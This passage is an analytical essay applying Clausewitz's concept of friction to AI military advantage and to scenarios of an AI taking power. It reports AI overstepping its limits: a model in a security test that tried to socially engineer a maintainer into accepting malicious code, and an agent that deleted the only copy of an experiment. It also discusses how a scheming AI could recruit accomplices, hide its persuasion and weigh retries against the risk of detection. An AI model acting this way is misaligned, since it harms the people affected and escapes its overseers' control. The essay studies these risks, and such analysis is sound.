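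### Would a lead in AI be decisive?

Some writers expect the first country with very advanced AI to gain a decisive advantage, meaning that it could impose its will on all rivals. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, cites the Gulf War as a precedent in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He puts the coalition's technological lead over Iraq at 20 to 30 years and notes that the coalition defeated a large, dug-in army in 100 hours of ground fighting. He expects superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, to compress decades of military research into a few years, so a lead of a year or two could have the same effect.

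Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, expects smaller gains from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Opponents in war learn to be unpredictable, which limits what intelligence can achieve. A genius who plays rock, paper, scissors against someone choosing at random wins no more often than anyone else. Germany's attack on France in 1940 relied on deception, and it could have ended with the German forces encircled if the French and British had seen through it sooner. An AGI might have identified the attack as the best option available, though it would still have been a gamble.

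Weisiger also doubts that speed would be decisive. In Ukraine, both sides countered drones with jamming and nets. Equipment doesn't survive long under modern firepower, so even an army run by AGI could fight only as fast as its factories replaced its losses. Military strength also did not let the United States impose the governments it wanted on Afghanistan and Iraq.

The coalition met plenty of friction in 1991 and still won easily because Iraq met far more. Aschenbrenner's argument therefore depends on relative friction. He doesn't need to show that AI would abolish friction, and listing the difficulties an AI-equipped army would face doesn't refute him. Another weakness of his precedent is that it was a battlefield victory over a much weaker opponent. Saddam Hussein's government survived the war, although the coalition had not set out to overthrow it.

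Weisiger thinks the gap would be smaller against an advanced military, partly because AI would provide many of the benefits of speed well before AGI. The gap also depends on how fast each side puts its AI to use. If one country gets a new model two years before its rival but takes three years to build it into its forces, a rival that takes only one year will be ready at the same time. In an interview for OpenAI's paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), the former navy secretary Richard Danzig compared AI that a country can't put to use to a feast when "your jaw is wired shut".

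Weisiger's argument is weaker if one side gets decades ahead, because being unpredictable does not make up for having much worse weapons. Nuclear weapons are the hardest case. He thinks they will keep protecting the countries that have them, but he assumes they will stay easier to hide than to find. As an illustration rather than a forecast, Pruet and colleagues imagine AI making progress in undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the normal pace, and missile submarines might no longer be able to hide.

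Even then, friction would be a serious problem for the attacker, which would have to destroy every submarine. With an independent 97% chance of destroying each of ten submarines, it would destroy all ten only about 74% of the time, and one survivor could destroy several cities. The Gulf War coalition could let half the Republican Guard escape and still win, but a similar mistake could be catastrophic for a country trying to disarm a nuclear power. A lead large enough to win battles may therefore still be too small to disarm a nuclear power.

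### Institutions outside the military

Similar arguments about civilian life mostly don't mention Clausewitz. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, because people and organisations take time to change how they work. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that slow experiments, missing data and human institutions limit the returns to intelligence, though he still expected AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge (2025) uses the word "friction", but without mentioning Clausewitz, in its criticism of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses humans at all tasks by the end of 2027. It objects that the scenario gives too little attention to politics, bureaucracy, public protest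 and the difficulty of building robots quickly. The AI 2027 team answered Narayanan and Kapoor in July 2025 that many professionals had taken up chatbots without waiting for their institutions. That is a fair reply about tools an individual can start using alone, but a hospital or a ministry can't change its procedures that way. Institutions are less of an obstacle in the scenario because AI first speeds up AI research inside a single company, where few outside institutions can slow it down, and governments afraid of losing a race then remove the rules for everyone else.

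## Would friction stop or slow an AI pursuing its own plans?

Some researchers worry that an advanced AI could develop goals its makers never intended and take power from people in order to reach them. The writer Adam Elkus (2023), in *AI Can't Beat Stupid*, used Clausewitz to argue that stories of this kind overrate intelligence. He had in mind a scenario in which an AI with no body and only an internet connection bribes, blackmails and persuades enough people in positions of trust to cause a catastrophe. His argument runs roughly as follows:

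1. An AI without a body depends on people to act for it.
2. People are hard to predict and steer. They have interests of their own, they lie, and they sometimes do things that hurt themselves.
3. Being more intelligent doesn't remove this difficulty.
4. Takeover stories give friction only to the humans, while the AI's own plans run smoothly.

Elkus concludes that the stories of AI takeover are bad science fiction, but he concedes that his objections do not "decisively refute" such scenarios.

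Elkus's main example is Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Putin planned it largely alone and needed to know who would fight and who would collaborate. Informants, spies and senior officers each told the next person up what that person wanted to hear, and Putin was too isolated to notice. He also points to the pandemic, when American public health bodies had enormous brainpower and still failed to get the public to wear masks. People also game machines, as when Uber and Lyft drivers colluded to trigger price surges in the software that managed them.

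The Putin example gives Elkus limited support, because Putin had by then ruled Russia for two decades, which he could do only by getting other people to carry out his wishes. AI's dependence on people has also weakened since 2023, because AI agents (models that carry out tasks by operating software themselves) can now do long jobs on computers with little help. They still need people for most things outside computers, such as running a power station. The fourth premise is a fair criticism of the stories, but it doesn't show how much friction a real AI would meet.

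### How well can AI steer people?

The second premise is the easiest to test. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and human experts argue for policy positions in text conversations with members of the British public. Debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition raised people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic. The AI models raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by about 21p, compared with 7p for talking to a professional fundraiser.

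The AI models seem to have won by writing more. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the models to human speed and length, they only tied with debaters who had since been coached. This matters for Elkus's argument because an AI that wins by supplying more claims doesn't need to predict how each listener will react.

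But an AI that can persuade people on average cannot necessarily rely on any one of them. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, so about half did not. An accomplice would also have to do something far riskier than change their mind about a policy, and might have to keep doing it for months. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again, a median of ten months later, the AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

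A scheming AI would also want to hide what it was doing, which seems to remove most of its influence. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran an experiment with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy. This moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. The covert chatbot had to wait for the policy to come up naturally, so its small effect may be due more to lack of opportunity than to the weakness of hidden arguments. Being open also reduces influence. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a card that disclosed a chatbot's persuasive intent and its instructions made the chatbot less persuasive on all 60 issues tested.

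Outside experiments, people can ignore the AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports that only 1.7% of the voters one American campaign targeted with AI text messages replied, and that 10–20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. He takes this as a sign that AI persuasion barely works in practice, which is a reasonable reading for elections. But at those rates, a million messages would bring 17,000 replies and roughly 1,700 to 3,400 long conversations, which might be enough for an AI looking for a dozen accomplices. However, the other 983,000 people would also have received the message, and any of them could report it.

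A model has already tried something similar on a small scale. In *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute describes a cyber security test in which a model went beyond what it had permission to do. Among other things, it used social engineering to try to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

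A more theoretical version of Elkus's second premise is that some human behaviour is unpredictable in principle. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) note that neurons can behave chaotically and suggest that this might make people harder to manipulate, even for a superintelligence. Jeffrey Heninger used a simplified game of pinball to illustrate the limits of prediction in an analysis for the research group AI Impacts.

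A ball bounces between three round disks on a flat, frictionless board. Each disk has radius R, and neighbouring disks are at least L apart. Suppose two balls travel towards a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart. Because the disk is curved, they strike it at slightly different angles, and the bounce doubles that difference. By the time they reach the next disk, they are at least 2L/R times d apart. With disks of radius 2 cm set 5 cm apart, the gap grows at least fivefold with every bounce.

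When errors grow this fast, no measurement can predict the ball's path for long. If the first error is the size of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, then after 12 bounces it is 5¹² times larger, or 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. Measuring the start a thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction by only about four bounces, and quantum mechanics rules out measuring much more precisely than an atom's width.

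The calculation is correct, but it assumes the player launches the ball and then only watches. Critics replied that controlling a system is different from predicting it. Suppose a machine nudged the ball after every bounce, cutting the error back to a tenth of a millimetre. The error would grow to half a millimetre by the next bounce, but the machine would correct it again and could keep the ball bouncing indefinitely. Fast correction can therefore replace a long forecast. Engineers use it to hold the turbulent plasma in experimental fusion reactors, which nobody could steer by working out its path in advance.

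Heninger himself observes that professional pinball players avoid the disks by catching the ball on a flipper and sending it up the same reliable ramp again and again. An AI could likewise choose plans that avoid whatever it can't predict.

Chaos does count against some plans. In *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), AI Impacts discusses a story in which an AI says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice, setting off a long chain of events that ends in human extinction. No intelligence could plan such a chain of events, but AI Impacts accepts that intelligence gives some advantage even under chaos, and doubts that humans with narrower AI tools could compete with a superintelligence.

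The control reply is limited because an AI can correct errors quickly only if it soon sees the result of each action and can act again. That is easy with a computer program and harder with a government that takes months to respond. It is harder still for an AI in hiding, since every correction is another chance for someone to notice it.

### How errors build up in long tasks

AI agents already carry out plans with hundreds of steps, which provides direct evidence of how their errors accumulate. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same arithmetic as the twenty-step plan. If a model gets 99% of steps right and never corrects itself, its chance of success falls to one half after 69 steps. At 99.9%, that takes 693 steps. A small gain in reliability therefore makes much longer plans possible.

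They then tested models on a task that needed no planning. Each model received a list of words, each paired with a number, and had to keep a running total as the researchers named one word after another. Without reasoning before each answer, even the best model in the first experiment fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Its error rate also rose as the task went on. When the researchers planted wrong answers in a model's record of its earlier answers, it made more mistakes on later turns.

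Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in one go and be right at least 80% of the time, or about one error per 10,000 steps if errors are independent. Claude 4 Sonnet could add up 432 at the same success rate. These models are more than a year old and newer ones are better, but the task is unusually simple, because keeping a running total doesn't involve an opponent, missing information or a choice of plan.

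Agents meet more friction in messier work. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs in which agents fixed software, operated computers or analysed biological data. After a first mistake, the agent still completed the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% it never noticed the mistake. A step was 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. Some of that ratio may come from hard tasks on which an agent does badly throughout, so it may overstate how much one error causes the next.

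Whether agents recovered depended largely on feedback. Agents fixing software often failed to see their own mistakes, but error messages and failed tests helped them recover. Agents operating computers noticed more of their mistakes but stayed stuck because they had little to indicate what to do instead. The pinball case similarly suggests that an agent can tolerate many errors if something exposes them early.

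Software can also make it very easy to retry. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that returns an agent to an earlier state so that it can try another route. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model to compare several attempts at a task and keep the best, which raised success from 81.8% to 90.2% on one set of computer tasks but by only about three points on the other two. Sinha and colleagues found that taking a majority vote among several attempts helped only slightly, which would make sense if the attempts tend to share the same mistakes.

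Some steps also can't be undone. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The deletion destroyed weeks of computation, but the run still counted as a success because the agent finished the task.

### Sixty-four copies and one program

Clausewitz thought much of friction arose because a battalion consists of individual men. Copies of one AI model have the same training and can read the same instructions within seconds, so they might coordinate far better than soldiers. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes in unusual detail what happens when many copies work together.

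Bun is a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs. Jarred Sumner, who created it and now works for Anthropic, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from one programming language to another. The translation took 11 days, and he thinks a small team of engineers would have needed a year.

About two minutes into the first full attempt, the copies started to wreck each other's work. One shelved the unsaved changes in a folder they shared, another brought changes back, and then a later command reset the folder to its last saved version. This was friction in the narrow sense. It arose even though the copies were identical and had the same task, because none of them knew what the others were doing. Sumner fixed it quickly by having the instructions rewritten to forbid the commands responsible and splitting the work among four folders, with 16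 copies in each. A battalion would have needed weeks of drill to change its habits that much. But a person had to notice what was going wrong, and Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching for more problems.

He also separated writing code from checking it. Two further copies reviewed each piece of code, seeing only the changes and assuming they were wrong. This fits a finding in *ReflectPO* (2026) that agents are worse at detecting and recovering from their own errors than at recognising errors from elsewhere. Bun's existing test suite was a second safeguard, since it makes about a million checks and did not depend on Claude's opinion of the code.

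It would be hard to design a large job with less friction. The old program defined exactly what the new one had to do, tests exposed errors within minutes, and nobody was trying to make the project fail. Things slowed down once it depended on other people. The new version was running inside Anthropic's own coding tool by 17 June, about a month after the rewrite, but Simon Willison (2026) found on 19 July that Bun's latest regular public release still dated from 12 May. The model itself became unavailable for a time because the US government imposed export controls, as Gergely Orosz reports in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*

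An AI's own plans would probably mix computer work with physical work. If a plan needed a year of programming and then a year to build a factory, doing the programming in 11 days would cut the total from 24 months to a little over 12. Making the AI ten times faster again would save about ten more days.

### When a failed attempt warns the opponent

Like the fighter pilots in Watts's trials, an AI might succeed despite friction if it suffered less than the other side, and governments are often slow and divided. This is probably the best reply to Elkus, because every difficulty he lists for the AI also affects the people trying to stop it.

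But people would start with an advantage. They own the data centres and can cut off the electricity, and the export controls on Fable took a leading model out of use without anyone having to outwit it. An AI would have to be capable enough to overcome that advantage. Elkus adds that people would also have machines to help them. That is somewhat reassuring if those machines are reliable, but much less so if they are copies of the model causing the trouble.

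Retries also help less against an opponent. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success and a 1% chance of alerting people, who then shut the AI down for good. Otherwise, the attempt fails unnoticed and the AI can try again. With unlimited attempts, the AI's chance of eventually succeeding is 5/(5+1), or about 83%. If each attempt instead has a 20% chance of alerting people, that chance drops to 5/(5+20), or 20%. More attempts can't raise that limit, so the AI would have to find a method that is more likely to succeed or less likely to be noticed.

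It is uncertain how often failures would go unnoticed. The model that tried to get malicious code into an open-source project was in a test, and its testers found out. Ordinary mistakes are much harder to spot, and an early attempt at something worse could look a lot like one. When Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first error in long agent runs, none found it in more than a third of the runs.
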